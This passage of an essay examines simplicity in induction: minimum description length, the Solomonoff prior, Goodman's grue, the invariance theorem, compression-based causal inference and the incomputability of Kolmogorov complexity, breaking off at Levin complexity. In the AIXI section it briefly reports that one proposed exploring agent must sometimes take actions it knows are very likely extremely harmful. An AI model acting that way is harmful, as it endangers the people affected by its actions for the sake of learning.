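Rissanen did not regard 2 to the power of minus L(H) as a degree of belief. According to Grünwald, he thought it a mistake to assume that any of the models under consideration had generated the data. On his view, a model is a language for describing regularities, and noise is the part of the data that cannot be compressed using that language, though a better model might later reveal a pattern in it.

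### A thousand tosses

Suppose you toss a coin 1,000 times and get 100 heads. If you assume that the coin is fair, each toss takes one bit, so the sequence takes 1,000. If you assume that it lands heads with a probability of 0.1, each head takes −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits and each tail takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits. The sequence then takes

100 × 3.32 + 900 × 0.152 ≈ 469 bits.

You also have to state the figure of 0.1, which takes about five bits. More bits would be wasted, because you can't distinguish very similar biases from 1,000 tosses. Using 0.11 instead of 0.10 would lengthen the description of the data by less than one bit. The number of biases worth distinguishing grows roughly as the square root of the number of tosses, n, so stating one takes about ½ log₂ n bits, which is about 5 when n is 1,000.

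| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the tosses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| It lands heads with probability 0.1 | 5 | 469 | 474 |
| The tosses came out in exactly this order: … | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

(I.e. leaving out the bit or two it takes to indicate which kind of hypothesis follows.)

The hypothesis that lists every toss fits perfectly, but it doesn't shorten the total description, because the hypothesis now contains all the bits that were in the data. You could shorten the list by using a shorter codeword for tails than for heads, but that would amount to using the biased-coin hypothesis. Likewise, only L(H) can distinguish Harman's polynomial from the doubling formula. In ordinary notation the polynomial is longer, because it is the doubling formula plus a product.

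How much complexity is justified depends on how much data there is. Suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. If we assume the coin is fair, describing the tosses takes 10 bits. If we assume a bias of 0.3, it takes 8.8 bits to describe the tosses and 1.7 to state the bias, or 10.5 in total, so the fair coin gives a slightly shorter description. With 30 heads in 100 tosses, the total is 100 bits for the fair coin and 91.4 for the biased one, so the biased coin gives a much shorter description. The fraction of heads is the same, but with 100 tosses, assuming the bias saves more bits than it takes to state it.

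The ½ log₂ n bits added for each free parameter are the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, measured in bits, so the two methods choose the same model in simple cases. Description length can also distinguish between hypotheses with the same number of parameters.

### Mendel's three to one

Mendel rounded his ratio from 2.98 to 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a difficulty for accounts that define simplicity by the number of adjustable parameters, since neither the hypothesis that the ratio is 2.98 nor the hypothesis that it is 3 has any.

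The two hypotheses differ in length, however. A common way to code a whole number is to write it in binary and put one zero in front for every digit after the first, so that the reader knows where the number ends. The number 1 then takes one bit and 3 takes three bits (011), so the ratio 3 to 1 takes four bits. In whole numbers, 2.98 to 1 is 149 to 50, which takes 15 + 11 = 26 bits. The ratio 2.98 to 1 fits Mendel's roughly 20,000 observations more closely, but this shortens the description of the data by only about a tenth of a bit. The total is therefore about 22 bits shorter with 3 to 1.

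That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of 3 to 1, because Mendel's data did not justify stating a ratio as precisely as 2.98. Half the base-2 logarithm of 20,000 is about 7, so seven bits would be enough to pick out a ratio near the observed one from an evenly spaced list. The advantage of 3 to 1 is then only three bits, which still favours the round number by odds of 8 to 1.

Enough evidence can also override the preference. If Mendel had kept counting and the ratio had stayed at exactly 2.98, the better fit would have offset the 22 extra bits after about 3.6 million plants. This is a good account of what Mendel did if we accept that the code for whole numbers was reasonable, since someone could invent a code in which 2.98 had the shortest codeword.

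### One code for a whole model

Grünwald considers L(H) the weak point of Rissanen's original proposal, since the same hypothesis can have a long description in one code and a short one in another. Newer versions give each model, such as the model of a coin with an unknown bias, a single code for the data, which avoids coding the individual hypothesis.

Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe several ways to construct such a code. The most important uses the normalised maximum likelihood. For two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, it works like this:

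| Result | Best-fitting bias | Probability with that bias | Divided by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Two tails | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Head, then tail | ½ | ¼ | 0.1 |
| Tail, then head | ½ | ¼ | 0.1 |

The probabilities in the third column add up to 2.5, so no code can have the lengths they imply. Dividing each by 2.5 makes them add up to 1 and lengthens every codeword by log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3 bits. This increase is the model's complexity. The fair-coin model gives each of the four results a probability of ¼. These probabilities already add up to 1, so the model's complexity is zero.

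For 1,000 tosses, the complexity of the unknown-bias model is about 5.3 bits. This is close to the five we used for stating the bias, but it doesn't require anyone to choose how to write the bias down. It depends only on how well the model can fit each result that might have occurred. For each result, we can compare a code's length with the length under the bias that fits that result best. No other code has a smaller excess in the worst case.

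This measure can separate models with equal numbers of parameters. Grünwald discusses two two-parameter formulas from psychophysics for how bright a light of intensity x appears, Stevens's y = axᵇ and Fechner's y = a ln(x + b). Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many noisy four-point samples from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens's formula fitted better in 67% of the samples, although the data came from Fechner's. Stevens's formula is more flexible, so it has a higher complexity. If both formulas fit equally well, the newer methods select Fechner's.

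The user still has to exercise some judgement, because for many common models the sum in the third column is infinite and the user must weight the parameter values to make it finite. Grünwald and Roos call these weights a luckiness function. They resemble a prior, but the user can give a value a large weight without believing it is true. The user may hope that the value will predict well enough while data are scarce, even if they expect to replace it later.

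It is also still necessary to code the choice between models when there are many of them. Suppose a researcher has 100 possible causes of an illness and wants to say which ones matter. One code states how many matter and then which ones. If three do, this takes

log₂ 101 + log₂ 161,700 ≈ 24 bits,

because there are 161,700 ways to choose three causes out of 100. If the researcher had had only those three causes on the list, naming all three would have taken just two bits. A penalty that only counts parameters is the same in both cases, although it is much easier to find three causes that fit by accident when there are 100 to choose from.

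Grünwald and Roos single out one of the newer codes, the switch distribution, which combines almost the best properties of the Akaike and Bayesian criteria for choosing models. They also report that minimum description length, like Bayesian inference, can perform badly when every model under consideration is wrong, unless it is modified. This limitation is serious because the method's founder refused to assume that any of the models was right.

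### The Solomonoff prior

Rissanen's original method selects one hypothesis. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff had proposed keeping all of them, and using every possible program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. Imagine feeding a universal computer, one that can run any program, with zeros and ones from a fair coin. The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, writes it as

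M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum leaves out programs that only extend one already counted with digits that have no effect. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth, so short programs count most. The predicted probability that a given digit follows x is the prior of x with that digit appended, divided by the prior of x.

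Suppose a 20-bit program prints the endless sequence you are observing. That program alone contributes 2⁻²⁰ to M(x), so M(x) never falls below 2⁻²⁰, however many digits you have seen. The codewords for your observations therefore never take more than 20 bits in total. Each time the prior gives the digit that comes next a probability below ½, that digit's codeword takes more than one bit, so the prior makes fewer than 20 such mistakes over the whole endless sequence.

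A similar guarantee holds for data that involve chance. If some computable process generates the data, then with probability 1 the predictions converge to the true probabilities. A process is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that computability is a very general assumption, but that it is hard to assess whether nature satisfies it.

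A weaker guarantee holds for every sequence. The Solomonoff prior's total code length exceeds that of any given computable prediction method by at most a fixed number of bits. If the sequence has no computable pattern, all the methods may predict badly, and the guarantee is only that the Solomonoff prior won't do much worse than the others.

Supporters often take these results to vindicate Ockham's razor. *Algorithmic Information Theory* presents the prior as a compromise between Ockham and the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits. Solomonoff thought the prior could serve as a "gold standard" for other methods of induction.

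Sterkenburg objects that the proof doesn't depend on simplicity. The calculation with the 20-bit program needed only that the program had some weight above zero. If we shuffled the weights among the first million programs, so that many long ones outweighed many short ones, the predictions would still converge. He also shows that we can define the same class of priors without giving short programs more weight, by replacing the fair coin with a different source of random digits.

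He is right about convergence in the long run, but the weights affect how long it may take. A program with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ limits the mistakes to fewer than 20, while one with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ allows nearly 1,000. Giving short programs the larger weights therefore helps if the data have a short program. As with the error bound for short codewords, the mathematics does not show that the data have one.

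For more limited computers, the link between simplicity and probability is looser. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines simple outputs that have a low probability. In a test with one simple kind of machine, predictions based on complexity were right only 63% of the time. The paper concludes that the simpler hypothesis is often more probable in such settings, but that exceptions are not rare, which somewhat weakens the argument for preferring simple hypotheses. Nobody can compute the full Solomonoff prior, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that no computable approximation behaves the same way in the long run.

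### Short descriptions and explanations

A short description of the facts may not explain them. The biased-coin hypothesis more than halves the length of the record of 1,000 tosses, but it doesn't explain why heads are rare. The coin might have a lump of lead in it, or the person tossing it might be a skilled cheat. Adding either cause to the hypothesis takes extra bits without shortening the record further, so a rule that minimises description length will leave the cause out.

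Including the cause can shorten the total description if there is more data to describe. If we also want to describe how the coin balances on a knife edge and how it lands when other people toss it, mentioning the lump of lead may shorten all three records. Mendel's 3 to 1 ratio is similar. The ratio alone doesn't specify a cause, but the theory that each parent passes on one of two hereditary factors implies both the ratio and the results of crosses he had not yet made. Explanations that unify many facts do score well on description length, but only because they compress those facts, and a summary that compressed them equally well without including a cause would score just as well.

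There is a particular problem with causal direction. A falling barometer and a coming storm tend to occur together, and we can describe the records in either order. We can record the barometer first and then the storms, given what the barometer did, or the other way round. By the rules of probability,

P(barometer) × P(storm given barometer) = P(storm) × P(barometer given storm),

so if we already know the probabilities, the two descriptions have exactly the same length. The data alone give no reason to prefer one direction. If there is a difference, it must be in how many bits it takes to describe the probabilities themselves.

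### Cause and mechanism

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, proposed using that difference to find the cause. They assume that the cause and the mechanism that turns it into the effect are independent, so knowing one doesn't help describe the other. The shortest description of the cause and effect together is then a description of the cause followed by a separate description of the mechanism. If the effect is treated as the cause, the two parts usually share information, and describing them separately repeats it.

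In their main example, a variable with two values shifts the centre of a bell curve. Suppose a heater is on half the time, at random. When it is off, the room's temperature follows a bell curve centred on 16°C, and when it is on, the curve is centred on 20°C. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1°C. If the heater is the cause, we need almost no information to describe how often it is on, and three numbers to describe the mechanism: the midpoint between the two centres (18), the distance from the midpoint to each centre (2) and the standard deviation (1).

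Now suppose that the temperature operates the heater. We need the same three numbers to describe the temperatures, which cluster around 16°C and 20°C. We also need a rule for the probability that the heater is on at each temperature, which is 50% at 18°C and rises steeply to 98% at 19°C. The rule takes two more numbers, its midpoint and its steepness, though we could calculate both from the first three. If each number takes 10 bits, the separate descriptions take 30 bits with the heater as the cause and 50 with the temperature as the cause.

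The overlap itself suggests that the temperature doesn't control the heater. If it did, the control would have to switch at exactly the midpoint between the humps, with exactly the right steepness, which would be a strange coincidence. An independently chosen setting, such as 17°C, would almost certainly not have produced two neat bell curves.

Janzing and Schölkopf prove that, apart from a constant, the wrong direction can never take more than twice as many bits as the right one. They also conclude that if neither direction gives separate descriptions as short as the best joint one, we should reject both and suspect something else, such as a hidden common cause. A rule that only picks the better of two hypotheses can't reject both, so this offers a partial answer to the problem of the bad lot.

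Assuming that cause and mechanism are independent is reasonable for a heater that someone switches at random, but much less so for things that people or evolution have adapted to their surroundings. If an engineer chooses a thermostat's settings to suit the local climate, for example, the mechanism will contain information about the cause.

It is also unclear what we should measure. Janzing and Schölkopf admit that a coin's true probability of heads may have no finite description, and that calling the coin complex for that reason would be artificial. They suggest describing probabilities only to a certain accuracy. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) reports the further objection that it is hard to give the proposal empirical content, because observations can never completely determine the probabilities.

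Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, give up the claim to find the true causal direction when we know nothing about the kinds of distribution involved or about what anyone has intervened on. They define "algorithmic causality" as a property of the program we select, not of the data. Suppose we have records of health and sleep from many countries. If sleep depends on health in the same way everywhere, a program that stores this dependence once and reuses it is shorter than one that stores a different dependence for each country. By their definition, health then causes sleep. The definition is coherent, but it does not guarantee that treating patients' health would change their sleep, which someone deciding which of the two to treat needs to know.

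Tests of practical versions have had mixed results. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, compared methods on real pairs of variables whose causal direction is known. All the methods assume that there is no hidden common cause. Those based on description length or closely related ideas identified the cause in about 59% to 73% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Brogueira and Figueiredo argue that earlier methods barely measured the complexity of the cause. When they scored the pairs using only that part of each earlier method, the results were close to chance. Their own method measures it more carefully and was right in up to 72% of cases, about as often as the best earlier one. The theory also predicts that when one part of the description favours the wrong direction, the other part will compensate, but they did not find this pattern.

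Some results on artificial data were far worse than chance. On one set, two methods were right every time, but SLOPE, an otherwise successful method, was right only 7% of the time, and the new method did no better. For those data, the direction with the shorter description, as SLOPE measures it, was nearly always wrong.

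## Does the measure depend on the language used?

To measure a hypothesis by its length, we need a language to write it in, and a different language can reverse the ranking. Harman counts 7 symbols in his doubling formula, F(X) = 2X, and 28 in the polynomial that fits the same four measurements. But suppose we introduce a new operation, ◇, by the rule

A ◇ B = A × B + (B − 1)(B − 3)(B − 4)(B − 9).

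The polynomial is now F(X) = 2 ◇ X, which is no longer than F(X) = 2 × X.

Someone who grew up with ◇ could say that multiplication is only an abbreviation, just as we might object that ◇ is. Since 0 ◇ B is the added product, they can define A × B as (A ◇ B) − (0 ◇ B). In their notation, doubling is F(X) = (2 ◇ X) − (0 ◇ X), which is longer than the polynomial. Harman concludes that there is no objective way to decide which expressions are abbreviations.

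### Grue and bleen

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem with ordinary words. In Sober's version, something is grue at a given time if it is green and the time is before 2050, or if it is blue and the time is later. It is bleen if it is blue before 2050 or green later. Sober calls these properties "grulers", by analogy with colours. Suppose every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. Two hypotheses fit these observations, and we can state each of them in either vocabulary:

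| | In terms of colours | In terms of grulers |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | All emeralds are green | All emeralds are grue until 2050 and bleen afterwards |
| Second hypothesis | All emeralds are green until 2050 and blue afterwards | All emeralds are grue |

The two sentences in each row say the same thing. The first hypothesis is shorter in English, but the second is shorter for people who have the words "grue" and "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue". Counting the changes that each hypothesis posits doesn't settle which is simpler, because the first posits a change of gruler and the second a change of colour. In a language with all four words, the shortest statements of the two hypotheses are equally long.

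There is no logical reason to prefer either pair of words. We needed a date to define "grue", but someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green" as "grue before 2050 or bleen afterwards". One could reply that we can see that an emerald is green without checking the date. Harman answers that it is unclear how, in general, to separate words for what we observe from other words, and that many interesting hypotheses don't use observational words in this way.

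Sober points out that a measure of simplicity based on probability would be the same in every language, since two sentences that say the same thing must have the same probability. But we often don't know the probabilities, which is why we turned to description length. If we calculate the probabilities from description lengths, they will depend on the language too.

### Kinds of thing

Even parsimony, which concerns what exists rather than how we describe it, depends on language, because the number of kinds depends on how we classify things. Suppose that particles can be light or heavy, and positively or negatively charged. One theory posits light positive particles and light negative ones, while another posits light positive particles and heavy positive ones. If we sort particles by mass, the first theory has one kind and the second has two. If we sort them by charge, the first has two kinds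 and the second has one. Sorting by both gives each theory two kinds, but adding a further property, such as spin, could give either theory more kinds than the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that philosophers who want to take their principles from scientific practice, without any prior metaphysics, have a harder time justifying a particular division.

### The invariance theorem

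For universal computers, a theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. Let K₁(s) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a string s on one universal computer, and K₂(s) its complexity on another. Let a be the length of the shortest program that makes the first computer imitate the second, and b the length of the shortest program that makes the second imitate the first. Then, for every string s,

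K₁(s) ≤ K₂(s) + a and K₂(s) ≤ K₁(s) + b.

Müller gives a short proof in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Putting the imitation program in front of the shortest program that prints s on the second computer produces a program that makes the first computer imitate the second and print s. This combined program has K₂(s) + a bits, so the shortest program for s on the first computer cannot be longer than that. Exchanging the two computers proves the other inequality.

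The imitation program works like a dictionary. Someone who speaks only of grulers can express any of our hypotheses by first defining "green" and "blue" and then copying our sentence. The definitions take the same number of bits however long the hypothesis is, so a 100-bit dictionary adds little to a million-bit description.

But the dictionary can be any length. Müller considers a string of a million random bits, which an ordinary computer almost certainly can't print from a short program. He defines a second computer that prints this string when its program is the single digit 0. If the program begins with 1, the second computer skips the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. The second computer is still universal, and the ordinary computer's programs need only one extra bit to run on it. But the string's complexity falls from about a million bits to one, and its prior probability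 rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) to more than ½.

We could also let the program 0 stand for Harman's polynomial, and then no formula would be simpler. Much smaller changes to the language matter too, because shortening one hypothesis by 100 bits relative to another multiplies its prior odds by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At five bits per symbol, the polynomial's 21 extra symbols take about 100 bits, and the operation ◇ removes that whole difference.

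Sterkenburg points out that the effect of changing computers depends on whether we choose the computers or the sequence first. If we choose two computers and then look at longer and longer parts of a sequence, the difference in complexity per digit between them shrinks to zero. But for a sequence fixed in advance, we can choose two computers that give complexities differing by any amount.

### Looking for the right words

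Goodman's solution relied on the history of the words. People have often used "green", but not "grue", to extend a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones. He called words like "green" entrenched, and argued that we prefer to make predictions with them, other things being equal. Harman sees a risk that this is trivial, because it may mean only that we have extended the sorts of pattern we have extended. Past success doesn't favour "green" either, since anyone who predicted that the next emerald would be grue would also have been right every time. A community that had always used "grue" would be as justified as we are in appealing to entrenchment.

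David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of our habits, because the things that share them really resemble each other. He thought we should judge the simplicity of a system of laws in a language whose basic words name natural properties. If we knew which properties were natural, this would settle both the vocabulary and the division into kinds. But we learn about them mainly from physics, and physicists choose their theories partly for simplicity, so physicists who had always thought in terms like "grue" might end up with a different list. Even the correct list would leave some choices open, including the code for whole numbers, and the comparison between Mendel's 3 to 1 and 2.98 to 1 depends on that code.

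Harman counts steps of reasoning rather than symbols. On his account, a hypothesis is simple for you if you need few intermediate steps to get from it to the data. New notation doesn't make the polynomial simpler in this sense, because most people still have to unpack the definition and do several multiplications to find 2 ◇ 7. Something counts as a single step if you find it immediately obvious, so learning your multiplication tables makes hypotheses that involve multiplication simpler for you.

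"All emeralds are green" implies in one step that this emerald is green. To reach the same conclusion from "all emeralds are grue", you also have to note that it is not yet 2050 and rule out blue. But if you want to explain why the emerald is grue, the second hypothesis is quicker. Harman accepts this, but replies that we are interested in what is green, not in what is grue.

Harman's proposal seems the closest of the three to how people judge simplicity, and it explains why an artificial abbreviation persuades nobody. However, it makes simplicity depend on who is judging it. People interested in grulers could use the same reasoning to expect blue emeralds after 2050, and at most one of the two communities can be right.

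### Is there a best computer?

Müller looked for an objective way to rank computers, starting from the idea that unnatural ones are hard to imitate. His odd computer can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single digit, but the ordinary one needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the odd one. If a universal computer is fed random digits, each digit can turn it into a different universal computer, producing a random walk among computers. If the share of time the walk spends at each computer approached a fixed value, that share could serve as the computer's weight. Natural computers would have large weights, and a weighted average over all computers would give a probability for each string.

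Müller proved that the walk does not settle down. He constructed an endless series of universal computers in which the first reads one digit, the second two, the third three, and so on. Each turns into the next one unless all the digits it reads are zeros. Once the walk reaches the first computer, the probability that it will follow the series forever is at least

½ × ¾ × ⅞ × … ≈ 0.29.

The walk can therefore drift away and never return, so the weights he wanted do not exist.

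Suitable weights do exist for some smaller sets of computers, but someone has to choose the set. If we take such a set and relabel the strings its computers print according to some fixed rule, the relabelled computers have equally suitable weights but favour different strings. Exchanging "green" and "blue" after 2050 is a relabelling of this sort. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the computer will face this ambiguity.

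A more modest proposal is to choose an ordinary reference computer and allow only computers that can imitate it, and be imitated by it, using short programs. This excludes Müller's odd computer. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, object that it only moves the problem to the choice of the reference computer. They are right that this prevents the proposal from being objective, but the proposal is still useful because it limits how far anyone can favour a hypothesis by designing a language around it. The limit may be too loose for close comparisons, however. If each imitation program can have up to 1,000 bits, the rule allows a language that reverses the 100-bit difference between Harman's formulas.

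### Does more data solve the problem?

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the Solomonoff prior by arguing that the choice of computer matters only for short sequences. It admits that people have found it difficult to agree on what a natural computer is, but proposes lengthening a short sequence by putting what we already know in front of it, up to and including all of science, and then predicting how the combined sequence continues.

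This is a good reply if we choose the computer before seeing the data. If the dictionary between two computers has 100 bits, changing computers raises the limit on total mistakes by only about 100, even for an endless sequence. But the theorem doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, and one might happen in 2050. Until then, green emeralds can't count against the grue hypothesis, because it predicts them all. Evidence from other gemstones doesn't settle the matter either. If we point out that no stone has ever changed colour on a fixed date, a believer in grue can answer that no stone has yet changed "gruler", the counterpart of colour in the grue vocabulary.

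If a computable process generates the data, the predictions of any two versions of the Solomonoff prior will, with probability 1, eventually converge. Sterkenburg notes that without this assumption, for any two versions there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

### When the prior guides actions

Someone predicting a sequence sees the next digit whatever they predicted, but someone choosing actions sees only the results of the actions they chose, so they may never discover that their prior was wrong. For instance, doctors who are certain that a treatment is essential will never withhold it, so they will never see patients recover without it.

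Leike and Hutter prove a result of this kind for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected future reward. For any computable rule of behaviour, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives a high probability to a world that matches AIXI's other expectations exactly until AIXI breaks the rule, after which all rewards are zero forever. While AIXI follows the rule, this world predicts the observations as well as the alternatives do, so its probability never falls.

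Suppose that rewards are between 0 and 1 and that the punishing world has a probability of 99%. Breaking the rule then has an expected reward of at most 0.01, so AIXI will obey as long as obeying has a higher expected reward. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the rule predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly and earns an average reward of 1/3. AIXI never tries guessing at random, which would earn an average of 1/2.

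Requiring short imitation programs would not reliably exclude this prior. If the threshold is 0.01, the dogmatic computer needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. For the ordinary computer to imitate the dogmatic one, the program needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary computer, the rule and the threshold, which can all be short.

So AIXI has no equivalent of the invariance theorem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats this conclusion and notes that more exploration reduces the problem. One way to explore is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter point out, however, that one exploring agent that other researchers proposed must sometimes take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

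### Does the Solomonoff prior justify the razor?

Supporters of the Solomonoff prior argue that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth, because the prior favours short programs and converges to the truth. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, replies that the argument's conclusion adds nothing to its assumptions.

He relies on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that two collections of priors are identical. The first contains the Solomonoff prior for each universal computer. The second contains every way of spreading probability over all "effective" hypotheses using effective weights, and its definition doesn't mention program length. (A hypothesis is effective if a program can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below.) Choosing a computer is therefore the same as choosing a prior. Even a prior that gives most of its weight to a hypothesis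 everyone considers complicated would favour short programs on some computer.

All these priors assume that an effective process generates the data, as does the proof that they converge to the truth. The argument for the razor therefore amounts to saying that methods that assume an effective process are reliable if the process is effective. A similar result holds for any other countable set of hypotheses, whether or not they are simple.

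This objection is convincing. One could still choose a computer on which the short programs are the ones we ordinarily consider simple. Favouring short programs on that computer would be a genuine preference for simplicity, but convergence could not justify it, because convergence is guaranteed on the other computers too. Solomonoff spent a long time looking for an objective choice of computer, but in his later writings he accepted that the choice is subjective and expresses prior information.

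Research on neural networks has revived the appeal to Solomonoff. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that a network with randomly set parameters is more likely to compute a function that a standard compression method can describe briefly. The paper finds a qualitative similarity between this preference and Solomonoff's method, but adds that the philosophical question is not settled. Sterkenburg replied in 2026 that every prediction method favours whatever is short in some code. He finds it interesting that this particular code matches the networks' preference, and thinks this may help explain their success, but he doesn't think it connects them to a universal standard of simplicity. The study got similar results with other measures of complexity, which suggests that the codes people ordinarily use often agree on which functions are simple, but doesn't show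 that those functions are more likely to be correct.

### What a shared language can do

The invariance theorem also shows when two people with different languages must agree about which of two descriptions is shorter. Suppose the dictionary for translating in one direction is a bits long, and the dictionary for the other direction is b bits long. Changing languages can lengthen one description by at most the length of one dictionary, and shorten the other description by at most the length of the other dictionary. The difference between the two descriptions therefore changes by at most a + b bits, so a description that is shorter by more than a + b bits in one language is also shorter in the other.

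For the coin that landed heads 100 times in 1,000 tosses, the biased-coin hypothesis led the fair-coin one by 526 bits. If the dictionaries are 200 and 300 bits long, a total of 500, the biased coin wins in both languages. Mendel's ratio of 3 to 1 led 2.98 to 1 by only about 22 bits, so switching languages could reverse that result. With more tosses at the same rate of heads, the biased coin's lead would grow while the dictionaries stayed the same length. The language therefore matters little if one hypothesis fits a large amount of data much better, but it can determine which one is preferred if they fit equally well.

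Even small differences in length can be useful to people who share a language. If they want to start by testing the hypothesis whose consequences are easiest for them to work out, it doesn't matter that other people would find a different one easier. And if they agree on a code before collecting data, the error bound for short codewords protects them from overfitting, whichever code they chose. But that bound assumes that the old and new cases come from the same source, and emeralds observed after 2050 are not a random sample of the emeralds observed before. To predict that they will be green, we have to assume that "green" is a better guide to the future than "grue". We cannot support that assumption by comparing the lengths of the two hypotheses, because we have to choose the words before we can measure them.

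## Can a machine compute the simplest explanation?

Even when we have agreed on a language for writing hypotheses, a machine may not be able to find the shortest hypothesis that fits the facts. If any program counts as a hypothesis, no general method can find the shortest one. If we limit how long each program may run, a machine can find it in principle, but the search may take longer than the universe has existed. Even if we measure simplicity only by the number of causes, as in diagnosis, there can be too many combinations to check.

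### Why no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* calls Kolmogorov complexity an excellent measure for quantifying Occam's razor, with "(only) one disadvantage", which is that it is incomputable. No program can output, for every string, the length of the shortest program that prints it.

To see why, suppose someone had written such a program. We could build it into a larger program that goes through all strings, shortest first, works out the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is more than a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are too few programs of up to a million bits to print every string.

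Suppose the part that measures complexity and the loop around it together take 50,000 bits. Stating the number 1,000,000 takes another 39 bits in the code we used for Mendel's ratio. A program of 50,039 bits would then print a string that no program of up to a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the program that measures complexity cannot exist. A longer measuring program would lead to the same contradiction, because we could replace a million with a larger number, and each doubling adds only two bits.

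A machine cannot reliably find the shortest program that prints a string by trying all programs in order of length, because some programs never stop. If a 300-bit program has run for a year without finishing, it may be stuck in an endless loop, or it may be about to print the string. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for telling which.

We can still find upper limits on a string's complexity by running all programs side by side, giving each a little more time in turn. Whenever one prints the string and stops, the string's complexity is at most that program's length. The limit falls as shorter but slower programs finish printing the string, and it eventually reaches the true value, but we have no general way to know when it has.

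Lower limits are much harder to find. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that for any formal system there is a number L such that nobody can use the system to prove that a particular string has a complexity above L, even though nearly all strings do. The reasoning is similar. If such a proof existed for a large L, a short program could search for it and print the string, so the string's complexity would be low after all. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) reports that L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines.

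A machine can show that a hypothesis is not the simplest by finding a shorter one, but it generally can't prove that a hypothesis is the simplest once the lengths exceed a few thousand bits. For example, a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, but we may be unable to prove this for any particular record.

### Approximations that never agree

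No program can compute the Solomonoff prior either, but a program can approximate it from below, because each new program found to print x adds to the total for x. Predictions are harder to approximate because the probability of the next digit is one such total divided by another, and the ratio can go up or down as both totals rise. An approximation can therefore converge to the right prediction without getting closer at every step.

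Supporters reply that real machines can approximate the prior. They answer worries about the choice of computer by saying that different versions of the prior converge. Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that nobody can rely on both replies, because the approximations need not converge.

His argument uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable method of prediction, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s that starts with 0 and continues with whichever digit the method gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equally probable. One such method models the digits as tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. After the first 0, the model gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so we write 1. The digits are now equally probable, so we write 0. The model then gives 1 a probability of 2/5, so we write 1 again.

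The result is the simple alternation 010101…, yet the model never gives the next digit a probability above ½. A better method would learn to predict the alternation, but the same construction would produce another sequence whose next digit that method never gives a probability above ½. This new sequence is always computable, because we can calculate it by running the method. The Solomonoff prior avoids the problem only because it is not computable.

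So every computable approximation gives a probability of zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case they are not guaranteed to converge. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which shows that if one prior gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give a positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

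Suppose one prior puts all its probability on a fair coin, while another divides its probability equally between a fair coin and an endless run of zeros. After 20 zeros, the second prior makes the endless run about a million times as probable as the fair coin. The first prior gives the endless run a probability of zero, however many zeros appear.

We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. Neth answers that we would then be assuming more about the world than that it is computable, which the Solomonoff prior was supposed to avoid. Someone might also say that their real probabilities are the uncomputable ones, and that an approximation only estimates them. Neth doubts that a physical machine or a person could have uncomputable probabilities.

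This is a convincing objection to calling the prior a universal method that we can use, but it matters less to someone who only wants good predictions. Suppose an approximation gives some weight to every program that produces its digits within a certain time limit. It will learn any sequence that one of those programs can produce, for the same reason that the Solomonoff prior makes fewer than 20 mistakes on a sequence with a 20-bit program. Any sequence it fails to learn must take longer than the limit to compute. Two such approximations will agree in the long run about every sequence that is quick enough to compute, but we have to assume that our data are quick enough too.

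### Charging for running time

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues that the time needed to solve a computable problem is more than a practical matter. He argues that studying running time helps clarify philosophical topics such as Hume's problem of induction and Goodman's grue.

In the 1970s the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges for a program's running time as well as its length. The Levin complexity of a string s is the smallest value of

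length of p + log₂(running time of p)

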